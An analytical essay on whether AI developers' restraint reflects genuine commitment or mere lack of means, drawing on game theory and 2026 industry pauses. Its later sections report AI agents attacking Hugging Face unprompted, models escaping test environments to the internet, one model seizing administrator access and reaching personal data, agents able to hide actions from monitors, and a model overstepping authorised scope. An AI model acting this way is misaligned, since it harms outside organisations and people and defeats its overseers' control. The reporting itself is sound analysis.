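# Can an AI Developer's Lasting Commitment to Restraint Be Told Apart from a Lack of Means to Break It?

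## What counts as restraint, capability and commitment

In AI development, restraint means that a company does not train, use or release a system, or does so later or with more safeguards than it otherwise would. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made several public promises of restraint. Some of these promises concern models that nobody could build at the time, so when a company keeps one, it is hard to tell whether the company was committed to it or had no way to break it.

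Suppose a developer has a few thousand chips and promises never to train a model able to design a new pathogen. Training such a model would take a hundred thousand chips. After a year, the developer has trained no such model. An observer who knows about the chip shortfall can't tell from this whether the developer is committed, and would keep its word under temptation, or opportunistic, and would break its word once it benefited from doing so. Neither kind of developer could have trained the model.

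In Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as the Chinese firms Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. These companies made the same promise despite having very different amounts of computing power ("compute").

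A clean record is harder to interpret when the observer does not know whether the developer had the means to break its promise, such as compute, money, staff, know-how and a capable enough model. Suppose the observer gives even odds that the developer is committed and, independently, even odds that it has the means, and that an uncommitted developer with the means always breaches. After a year without a breach, three possibilities remain, all equally likely: a committed developer with the means, a committed developer without them, and an uncommitted developer without them. The probability that the developer is committed has risen from a half to two-thirds, but so has the probability that it lacked the means. If the observer then learns that the developer did lack the means, for example because it had no chips, the probability of commitment falls back to a half, whereas learning that it had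 the means would raise that probability to one.

So the uneventful year supports both explanations equally, and only evidence about means can separate them. Even evidence that the developer had the means would not prove commitment, because an opportunist with the means may have reasons to wait.

### Some terms of AI development

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds frontier models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes models and systems up to a year behind the state of the art. Under both definitions, the label depends on what rivals have built, so a company can lose it by not improving its models while rivals improve theirs.

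Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text, images or audio, from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Post-training takes less compute than pretraining but much more human labour.

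A shortage of chips therefore limits pretraining most. But pretraining compute has become a poorer guide to what a developer can do, so an outsider who counts chips measures only part of a developer's means. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to the growing importance of reinforcement learning and of the compute a model uses while it answers. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues describe distillation as a cheap way to gain capabilities, though one that cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs an existing teacher to copy.

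A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A safety framework is the published policy that ties safeguards to these thresholds, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company first tests its most advanced models for general abilities that tend to precede dangerous ones, including scientific reasoning, autonomy and advanced software engineering. It then assesses dangerous capabilities in more depth and rates each one low, medium, high or critical. The rating informs which safeguards it chooses and whether it deploys the model. Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative because,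 it says, understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. That is reasonable, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

### Three ways restraint can depend on capability

Restraint is capability-dependent if a change in the developer's means, its models' abilities or its place in the AI race would end it. A developer can be free of one of these constraints while another still limits it.

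**The developer lacks the means.** The Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation. The same source expected the launch to slip to early 2027 or later because of a new US rule that restricts Chinese firms' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI, a rival, expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses overseas compute.

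Neither delay was the company's choice, so neither counts as restraint in the sense defined above, though the release dates alone might suggest caution. And because Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge, either the pledge or the shortage could equally well explain why it has not released a very large model.

One account of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, illustrates how a company can move ahead once it gets the means, without changing its aims. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company first tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, with poor results. It then used allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training, and the work progressed.

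**The models are still below the level that the promise covers.** In this case the developer may have all the chips it wants, but the promise does not apply yet. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so no existing model fell under them at signing. Eight more companies joined that September under revised wording, which again covered only models above a "current most advanced model". This is not dishonest, since a promise about dangerous models has to be made before those models exist if it is to be made in time. But it does mean that the early years of compliance provide little evidence of commitment.

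**Restraint is easier for a developer that is ahead.** *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that each choose a speed of development, from a full stop to a flat-out race, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. In the strategy called pacing, a firm that is behind always races. A firm that is ahead races until it has outrun safety by a distance of its choosing, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the rival draws level, both firms hold back unless they are too far ahead of safety, in which case they race. The same firm would thus pause when ahead and race when behind, with profit as its motive throughout. An observer who saw the firm only while it led might well attribute its restraint to its character rather than its position.

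A developer that is far behind may also give up little by restraining itself. According to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*, American export controls have dissuaded many Chinese companies from pursuing state-of-the-art AI, and these firms apply the technology to everyday uses instead. If such a company promised not to build the world's most powerful model, it would only be giving up a goal it had already abandoned. This holds only while catching up looks hopeless, because a follower that sees a chance has a strong reason to hurry, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

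A company can be short of chips and also committed to restraint, so the shortage doesn't count against its sincerity. But its conduct so far cannot establish that it is committed.

### Commitment and credible commitment

In everyday speech, a commitment is a firm statement of intent, but game theorists use the word more strictly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. A commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through.

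Hammond and colleagues give an example of a commitment near the "impossible" end. The Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, the system would have been hard to call off. This made the threat believable but also very dangerous, because a launch set off by a false alarm would have been just as hard to stop. Binding oneself to restraint has a milder form of the same drawback. A developer that could not break its promise would be stuck if the promise turned out to be a mistake, or if a less careful rival pulled ahead.

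By this standard, a company's press release saying that it will not build something is at most a weak commitment. It binds the company only to the extent that breaking its word would lose it customers, staff or political goodwill. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, goes further and argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment "do not and cannot on their own" signal ethical intent. They do so only if the actors who make them also reliably behave that way. She therefore asks how hard a signal is to send without doing what it stands for. A promise not to train a model is a very easy signal to send for a developer that lacks the means to train it.

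If credibility depends only on what others believe, however, a worthless promise is credible whenever its audience is gullible enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, mentions a stricter test from game theory, in which others believe a promise because keeping it would be rational for the promiser when the time comes. The paper adds that in practice people may, on reflection, believe a promise that fails this test. For AI developers, the useful definition is close to the strict one. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the developer to keep it once breaking it becomes tempting.

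### Why a sincere promise can be irrational to keep

A teacher announces an end-of-term exam because she wants her students to study. They believe her, and they study. On the morning of the exam she already has what she wanted, and holding it would only give her a weekend of marking. If she cares only about the studying and her own time, she should now cancel. She wasn't lying when she announced the exam, and her aims haven't changed, but holding it is no longer the best plan.

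This problem is called time inconsistency. Students who can foresee the cancellation will not study in the first place. The teacher can solve the problem by handing the exam to an outside board that will hold it even if she later wants to cancel it. Giving up that freedom gives the students reason to believe her.

A developer's promise of restraint can go wrong in the same way. Many of its benefits come early, as it reassures regulators, attracts staff and perhaps calms rivals. By the time the developer could build the forbidden model, it has already collected many of those benefits and is only starting to give something up in return. If *B*(*t*) is what the developer would gain from a breach at time *t*, and *C* is what it would lose by breaking its word, a purely self-interested developer keeps the promise as long as *B*(*t*) < *C*. Suppose, with invented figures, that *C* is $1 billion.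 The promise is safe while the forbidden model would bring in $200 million. If technical progress raises that to $5 billion, a developer that made the promise sincerely has a strong reason to break it.

Patell and Guest call this kind of growth in *B*(*t*) the power shift problem. A penalty that looks heavy today may be small compared with what new capabilities would let the promiser gain. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the promiser itself comes to want something different, because new people take over or the old ones change their aims. Patell and Guest are writing about a state, but companies change their leaders and owners too. A larger penalty for breach helps against a power shift, but a type shift calls for a promise that binds successors who never made it and may not share the reasons for it.

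### Three views of what restraint reveals

Observers of AI companies disagree about how much they can infer from restraint under these conditions. On the most sceptical view, restraint is weak evidence of commitment until the developer would gain by breaking it. If *B*(*t*) has never exceeded *C*, an opportunist would also have held back, perhaps to look trustworthy.

Others hold that pauses reveal commitment when they require sacrifice, and they can cite the pauses that developers announced in 2026. Their argument depends on whether the developer really sacrificed anything, and whether an opportunist would have given up as much. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, leaders of rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh also record the critics' reply that government intervention could mainly protect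 established firms and their profits. If a company profits from the slowdown it asks for, the slowdown is weak evidence of its commitment to restraint.

The third view holds that restraint can last even when it is conditional on what rivals do. It does not require a committed developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two selfish firms can keep holding back if the shared danger is great enough, but they race when the risk is low. Whether restraint lasts then depends on how large the danger is and how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing. Unlike the other two views, this one holds that a developer's motives do not matter as long as its reasons for holding back persist. A sceptic will answer that a change in capability is likely to remove those reasons.

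## The view that restraint reveals little until breaking it pays

Sceptics about AI developers take their argument from international relations. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states with hostile aims often cooperate because other states could punish them if they didn't. A state that is growing stronger will face weaker constraints later, so its cooperation today may be a poor guide to its intentions then. A developer whose models and revenue are growing is in a similar position. A shortage of chips or fear of a regulator may hold it back this year but not in three years.

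### The signalling game

Patell and Guest model this worry as a simple game between two states. One state, the United States in their paper, is on course to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the other's survival. The other can start a war before that happens. The game also applies to companies if a developer replaces the first state and a regulator that can shut down its project replaces the second.

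1. Chance makes the developer either committed or opportunistic. The developer knows which it is, but the regulator knows only the odds.
2. The developer sends a signal, such as a public pledge or a large sum spent on safety, and chooses how costly to make it.
3. The regulator sees the signal and decides whether to shut the project down. A shutdown ends the game and hurts both sides.
4. If the regulator has waited, the developer acquires the means to breach and decides whether to use them.

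An opportunist gains a prize from a breach, while a committed developer gains nothing. A breach harms the regulator more than a shutdown would. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is worth 10, the regulator loses 10 from a breach, and each side loses 2 from a shutdown. If the regulator has seen no signal and thinks the developer is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, it expects to lose 5 by waiting and only 2 by shutting the project down now, so it does. Either type of developer would like to persuade the regulator to wait, and the game is about whether anything the developer can do should persuade it.

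### What an opportunist will pay to look committed

If the developer spends money on safety research and can never get it back, many people would take this sunk cost as a sign of good faith.

A committed developer will spend up to 2 in this way, since that is what it would lose in a shutdown. An opportunist will spend up to 12, because it avoids the same shutdown and also keeps its chance at the prize of 10. So the opportunist will match any sum that the committed developer is willing to pay. A sum above 12 would deter the opportunist, but it would deter the committed developer too. Patell and Guest prove more generally that no sunk cost can separate the two types in their game. The spending also doesn't change what the developer wants to do at the last step, because by then the money is gone whatever the developer does.

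The usual theory of costly signals avoids this problem because it assumes that honest senders can send the signal more easily or gain more from it. A state willing to fight, for example, will accept preparations for war that a bluffing state would rather avoid. With promises of restraint, however, the dishonest party has the most to gain from being trusted. The larger the future prize, the more it will sacrifice for that trust.

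The result assumes that both types of developer lose the same amount by sending the same signal, and that the committed developer places no value on restraint for its own sake. A critic can dispute this assumption. If giving up a product hurts an opportunist more than it hurts a committed developer, a sacrifice can tell them apart. But the size of the sacrifice alone doesn't show that this difference exists, so a sceptic will want other evidence for it.

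Yoder also describes how honest states often avoid conciliatory gestures because the gestures leave them exposed. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival, so even one committed to restraint may decline to pause. Outsiders therefore can't treat the absence of a gesture as proof of bad faith, and an opportunist can make smaller gestures without revealing its intentions.

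### Four kinds of cost

The idea that an actor can gain by binding itself is old. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how states could make their commitments more believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, then distinguished two ways leaders can back up what they say. They can sink costs, which means spending something at once, for instance by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because voters at home will punish them.

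Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) points out that this distinction conflates when the sender bears a cost with whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating the two gives four kinds of cost, which the examples below apply to an AI developer.

| | The developer pays whatever it does later | The amount depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost: it builds a safety laboratory | Reducible cost: it puts down a deposit and recovers it by keeping its word |
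| **It pays later** | Instalment cost: it pays for outside monitoring every year | Tied hands: it owes a heavy fine if it breaches |

Real signals usually combine these kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which the United States pays to build once and then to maintain every year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four kinds of cost to AI. It counts public promises to test models as tied hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Its examples of instalment costs include systems that track how data centres use their chips.

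Instalment costs fail in Patell and Guest's game for the same reason as sunk costs. An opportunist will pay years of monitoring fees if the eventual prize is large enough. Quek adds that the sender may stop paying. If a developer promises to give a tenth of its chips to safety research for five years, outsiders have to judge whether it will keep that promise too.

Tied hands work differently, because the developer is penalized only if it breaches. With a prize of 10 and a penalty of 6, an opportunist signs the pledge, waits, and then breaches for a net gain of 4. If the penalty is at least 10, it has no reason to breach. Patell and Guest find the same threshold for reducible costs, such as money that a developer places in escrow and loses if it breaks its word.

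A large enough penalty makes a developer's pledge reliable without showing whether the developer would have kept it anyway. A developer that wants to keep the pledge and one that is only deterred by the penalty will both sign it and keep it, so an outsider can't tell them apart. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling, which is easy to fall into here. A regulator may be satisfied with a reliable pledge until the penalty lapses or the gain from breaking the pledge exceeds it.

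In one exception, an opportunist reveals itself by refusing to sign. Suppose it fears losing the prize to a rival more than it fears a shutdown. If the penalty is more than 12, it would rather risk the regulator's response today than bind itself and watch the rival win. A committed developer without that fear would sign, so a harsh pledge does separate the two in this case. This is a reason to consider the penalties a developer declines as well as those it accepts.

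People do not always judge signals as the theory recommends. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story about a country that threatens war over territory, and asked how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average answer was 4.27 when the threat came with a high sunk cost and 3.42 when it cost nothing. With a low sunk cost the average was 2.99, which is not reliably different from the costless case. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels, from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a low cost and 4.95 with a high one.

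These were threats between imaginary countries, so the numbers don't apply to promises by AI companies. But the results suggest that a large, visible expense impresses people. Someone who reacts the same way to a developer's promise of restraint may trust it too much, because a developer waiting for a good opportunity to break the promise would have spent the money too.

### When the prize grows or the promiser changes

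The penalty in the game is fixed, but in a power shift the gain from a breach can grow to exceed it. Patell and Guest point out that if powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that now seem large enough to deter a breach could later seem trivial.

Finding out what the developer really wants may not be enough to solve the problem, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why. Two states could know everything about each other's strength and aims and still go to war if one is weak now but will soon be strong. The rising state would like to avoid war by promising generous terms for the future, but both sides can see that it will want better terms for itself once it is stronger. The state that is strong today may therefore prefer to fight while it still can, even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

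In Powell's simplest case, patient states go to war when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, even though neither has lied or misjudged the other. Here Δ is the coming rise in the weaker state's chance of winning, and *d* is the share of the value that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Similarly, a regulator that read every email inside an AI company might find only sincere intentions and still have grounds to worry, if the people who hold them would later benefit from dropping them.

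Powell's states keep the same aims throughout, whereas in a type shift the aims change. Patell and Guest add that observers may expect a change for the worse, on the familiar view that power corrupts. Rosenstock similarly observes that people may write a company's ethical principles sincerely, yet the statement may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because those who wrote it may not be the ones who decide, or may have left by the time the decision comes.

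Patell and Guest give a condition for when this danger outweighs the case for waiting. Let *p* be the chance that a developer committed today will have become an opportunist by the time it can breach, and suppose the penalty is too small to stop it then. The regulator should wait only if *p* is no greater than the loss from a shutdown divided by the loss from a breach. If those losses are 2 and 10, the limit is 20%. With a 10% chance of a change each year, *p* reaches 19% after two years and 27% after three. So a regulator certain of the developer's good faith today could let it approach the dangerous capability for two years but not three.

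A power shift and a type shift can look much the same from outside. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, The Next Web reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By his account, the company's circumstances had changed but its aims had not, though a critic could argue the reverse.

### A worked example

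Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that a developer is committed. All the figures in this example are invented.

For the first year, the developer has no means of breaking its commitment, so both types hold back. The observer's probability should still be 0.5 at the end of that year.

Next year the developer could breach and would profit from doing so. Let a committed developer hold back with probability 0.95, which leaves some room for accidents and bad decisions, and an opportunist with probability 0.2. If the observer sees restraint, the new probability of commitment is

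(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

The observer has learned more from a single year of temptation than from any number of years without it. How much more depends on the 0.2 probability that an opportunist holds back, which assumes that the opportunist is impatient. One that expects a much larger prize in a few years, and doesn't want to spoil its reputation for a small one, might hold back with probability 0.8. The same year of restraint would then raise the observer's figure only to 0.54. I think this is the sceptic's best point, because a developer can pass a test on purpose when it knows that a more valuable one is coming.

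The 0.83 falls over time if no new evidence arrives. If a committed developer has a 10% chance each year of turning into an opportunist, and no opportunist ever reforms, the figure after three years is 0.83 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.6. By then the observer has lost most of the confidence gained from the earlier evidence, though the developer has done nothing wrong. An observer therefore needs fresh evidence to keep trusting a developer, especially after its leaders or owners change.

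Now suppose the gain from a breach starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the penalty stays at 5. The gain is 2 after one year and 4 after two, so an opportunist keeps its word. After three years the gain is 8, and the opportunist breaks it. Doubling the penalty to 10 delays the breach by only one year. A penalty of 100, twenty times the original, delays it until year seven.

Before year three, the penalty for breaking the commitment was larger than the gain, so anybody would have kept a clean record. The observer can first learn something about the developer's character in year three, which is also when an opportunist does the damage.

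### How far the argument applies to companies

Patell and Guest have in mind a state with an overwhelming advantage over every other. Such a state might no longer need to care what others think of it, since they could do little to punish it. No AI company is in that position. One that breaks a promise still has to answer to courts, keep its engineers, renew its contracts and face the same regulators next year. These repeated dealings can give even an unscrupulous company a reason to protect its reputation.

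Rosenstock describes a model, from earlier work with Cailin O'Connor, that partly supports this reply. Players meet repeatedly, and each is tempted to take advantage of the other. A player who has done so can apologise, and cooperation can survive if false apologies carry a penalty or are hard to make. But it survives only if the same players meet often enough and some are willing to risk trusting first. An AI developer that expects a single AI model to decide the race has less reason to consider future dealings with its rivals.

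Knowing that penalties exist also doesn't tell us how large they are. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Customers may be no stricter with a developer that promised to withhold a powerful model and then released it, if the model is useful to them. Staff and courts may be less forgiving. The sceptic's condition therefore applies to companies as well as states, in the sense that a company's restraint reveals little until it stands to gain more by breaking its commitment than it would lose in total.

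A second reply is that an observer can be reassured without proof. Patell and Guest note that America's adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. Each doubt lowers the amount of reassurance they need. The regulator in the game doesn't need proof of good character either. With the figures above, it will wait as long as it puts the chance of a breach below 20%. After the year of temptation, it puts the chance that the developer is an opportunist at 17%, which would be low enough for it to wait, even allowing for an occasional lapse by a committed developer. After three years of possible type shift, that chance is 40%, which would be too high.

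An observer can also learn from restraint without being certain that the developer was tempted. In the earlier example, a year of restraint raised the probability of commitment from a half to two-thirds, even though the developer's means were unknown.

Early restraint can also help rule out the greediest developers. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently reveal themselves early because they want the prize too much to wait. A developer that held back when even a modest breach would have benefited it is probably not an opportunist of that kind, though it may be a more patient one. Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than making a threat believable, but still possible.

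A promise may also need to last only a limited time. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries might expect to catch up eventually, and so need reassurance only until they do. A developer's promise to withhold a model until it has adequate safeguards likewise has to last only until the safeguards exist. If safety work takes two years and the penalty for breaking the promise outweighs the gain for three, it doesn't matter that the gain keeps growing, though nobody knows either number in advance.

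### Five questions for any case of restraint

Rosenstock bluntly denies that outsiders can detect a developer's intentions. They can, however, use five questions to examine the conditions under which the developer held back.

1. **Could it breach?** A shortage of any one of the means, from chips to know-how, may be enough to explain its good behaviour.

2. **Would it gain?** The relevant gain is the one available at the time, minus whatever the developer would have lost by breaking its word. An opportunist will also count the larger prize it might forfeit by moving too soon.

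3. **What did it pay?** A delay may cost a great deal or almost nothing, depending on whether the product was ready and whether customers were waiting for it. CSET warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, so an official can easily mistake a cheap gesture for a sacrifice. The next thing to ask is whether an opportunist would have paid as much.

4. **Who can see?** A penalty deters only to the extent that somebody is likely to notice the breach. If outsiders would catch one breach in four, a penalty of 5 is worth only 1.25 to a developer that is weighing its chances, and a gain that starts at 1 and doubles every year will pass it within the first year.

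5. **Who can end the restraint?** It may be the chief executive, the board, a new owner, or a government that wants the capability for itself. If one person can cancel a promise in an afternoon, outsiders have to judge that person, and then whoever comes next.

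## The view that costly pauses reveal commitment

Sceptics want evidence from a time when a developer could have broken its word and would have profited from doing so. People with a more favourable view of the leading companies say there was some in 2026. They argue that a company gives something up when it has built a dangerous model, has customers waiting for it and still holds it back for months. A less advanced company couldn't make that sacrifice because it has no such model to hold back.

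Dario Amodei makes this case more fully than anyone else, though he is an interested party because he runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that his company had tried to put "prudence over profit" and that the industry now had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he claimed that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

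Amodei also explains why he did not ask for a slowdown earlier. In 2023, he says, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong, so nobody could have used the extra time well. In his account, restraint became worthwhile because the models grew more capable, whereas sceptics fear that restraint will end as capability grows.

His theory of how restraint spreads is harder to reconcile with the claim of sacrifice. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because staff and customers start asking for it. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for such a practice. If so, the talent that restraint attracts makes up for part of the sacrifice, and an opportunist might find restraint worthwhile too.

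A developer also gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without loss of commercial advantage. That makes it a better policy than slowing down alone, but weaker evidence of a developer's commitment. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed it within nine hours of the first essay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the talk of pacing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. Whatever his motives, Sacks proposed a sensible test, because a company loses ground to its rivals only if it slows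 down alone.

### Two lists of Anthropic's conduct

In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, published a list of actions by Anthropic that seemed to conflict with its stated mission. Amodei replied with his own list. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange.

Calvin's first four items concern Anthropic's growing power. It had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on compute to speed up its own research, and its Claude models now "led" 26% of AI development tasks. Two more concern its rules. Anthropic had removed a promise to slow or stop unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had added a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on using models inside the company. The rest concern its dealings with Washington and the public: a letter to Congress,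 later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for Claude's hacking of outsiders; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had done far more in the past year that was good for safety and bad for business. It had helped pass SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular. It had clashed publicly with the US Department of War in February, supported export controls on chips against the wishes of partners it depends on, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. He had argued in June that the government should be able to block model releases. He also cited Anthropic's long public risk reports, the delay to a model called Mythos, and filters against biological misuse so strict that biologists joke about them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also listed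 Anthropic's recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

Amodei called the first four of Calvin's items ordinary business that predated his appeal for pacing. He defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

Both lists can be accurate because they cover different things. Most of what Amodei cites are sacrifices Anthropic has already made, and in Patell and Guest's game an opportunist will make the same sacrifices if the later prize is large enough. Calvin mostly describes how much Anthropic will be able to do next year and how free it will be to do it. With more compute and looser rules, the company could gain more from a breach and would lose less, so an observer could accept every item on Amodei's list and still have grounds for concern.

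Much of Amodei's list isn't restraint in the sense used here, either. Lobbying for a law may lose a company friends, but it doesn't hold back any model. The biological filters do hold models back, and they are perhaps the most underrated item on the list. Anthropic loses customers over them every day, anyone with an account can test them, and competitors, according to Amodei, advertise their own looser rules. Still, a company afraid of being blamed for an epidemic would also install strict filters.

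### Pauses that followed an incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI then paused some of its training, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. OpenAI says that for two weeks in August it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. The pause thus delayed OpenAI somewhat but did not keep its best model off the market for long.

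A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments the company has since built.

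OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after its pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause, anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have believed the pause was still in force.

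Anthropic had a similar episode. An error with an outside partner left the environment for its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, which let four of its models reach real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gave itself administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data. NDTV reports that Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

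All of these companies had the means to carry on, but it is much less clear that doing so would have been in their interest. A developer whose agents break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so even an opportunist would probably pause to fix its safeguards. Suppose that after such an incident a committed developer pauses with probability 0.95 and an opportunist with probability 0.85. An observer who started at even odds and saw a pause should raise the probability of commitment only from 0.50 to about 0.53. These figures are invented, but the rise will be small whenever the two kinds of developer are almost equally likely to pause.

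The length of a forced pause might reveal more than the pause itself, since an opportunist would restart as soon as the immediate danger to itself had passed. To judge whether 11 days was long enough, outsiders would need to know whether the repairs worked. OpenAI says that its tests found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

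### Models held back after testing

The best case for the view is Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June. Until then, it offered them to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence, so that companies could secure their systems before such models became common. Amodei wrote in his October reply that releasing Mythos to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that the wait probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

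Here Anthropic plainly could have released the model, because it existed and partners were using it. A developer that lagged behind would not have had that choice. Anthropic would also have gained from a release, at least in sales. No public accident forced it to hold the model back, though the model's own abilities made it cautious.

The size of the sacrifice is harder to establish. The estimate is Amodei's, and a lead of several months makes waiting cheaper than it looks, because customers who want the best model can't yet buy an equivalent elsewhere. The profit-seeking leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model would also have paused here, until safety or its rival caught up. Amodei says that Anthropic released Mythos when stronger safeguards were in place, but by his own estimate much of the lead had gone by then, so the June release fits both commitment and profit-seeking. It would be a harder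 test if a rival caught up while the safeguards were still unfinished.

There are other possible reasons for the wait. Large models take a lot of compute to serve, and a company short of chips might limit access anyway. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has since bound itself to about $450 billion of cloud contracts. It clearly wanted far more capacity than it had, but that doesn't show that a shortage held Mythos back. A wave of cyberattacks carried out with Mythos would also have damaged Anthropic's business and reputation, so it had a reason to wait whatever its values.

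A developer could also withhold a model from the public while pursuing its own research as fast as it can. By Anthropic's own index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence of commitment than the training pauses, since OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product. But an assistant that oversteps its instructions is also a worse product, and a company that had just had to explain one escape had strong reason to avoid another. A month later Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost only one release in a quick succession of them.

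Outsiders have less information about **Meta's Muse**. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. How much the delay cost Meta depends on when it had originally planned to release the model and whether the model was otherwise ready. A delay of the same length would hurt Anthropic more, because Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, while Meta also has a large advertising business.

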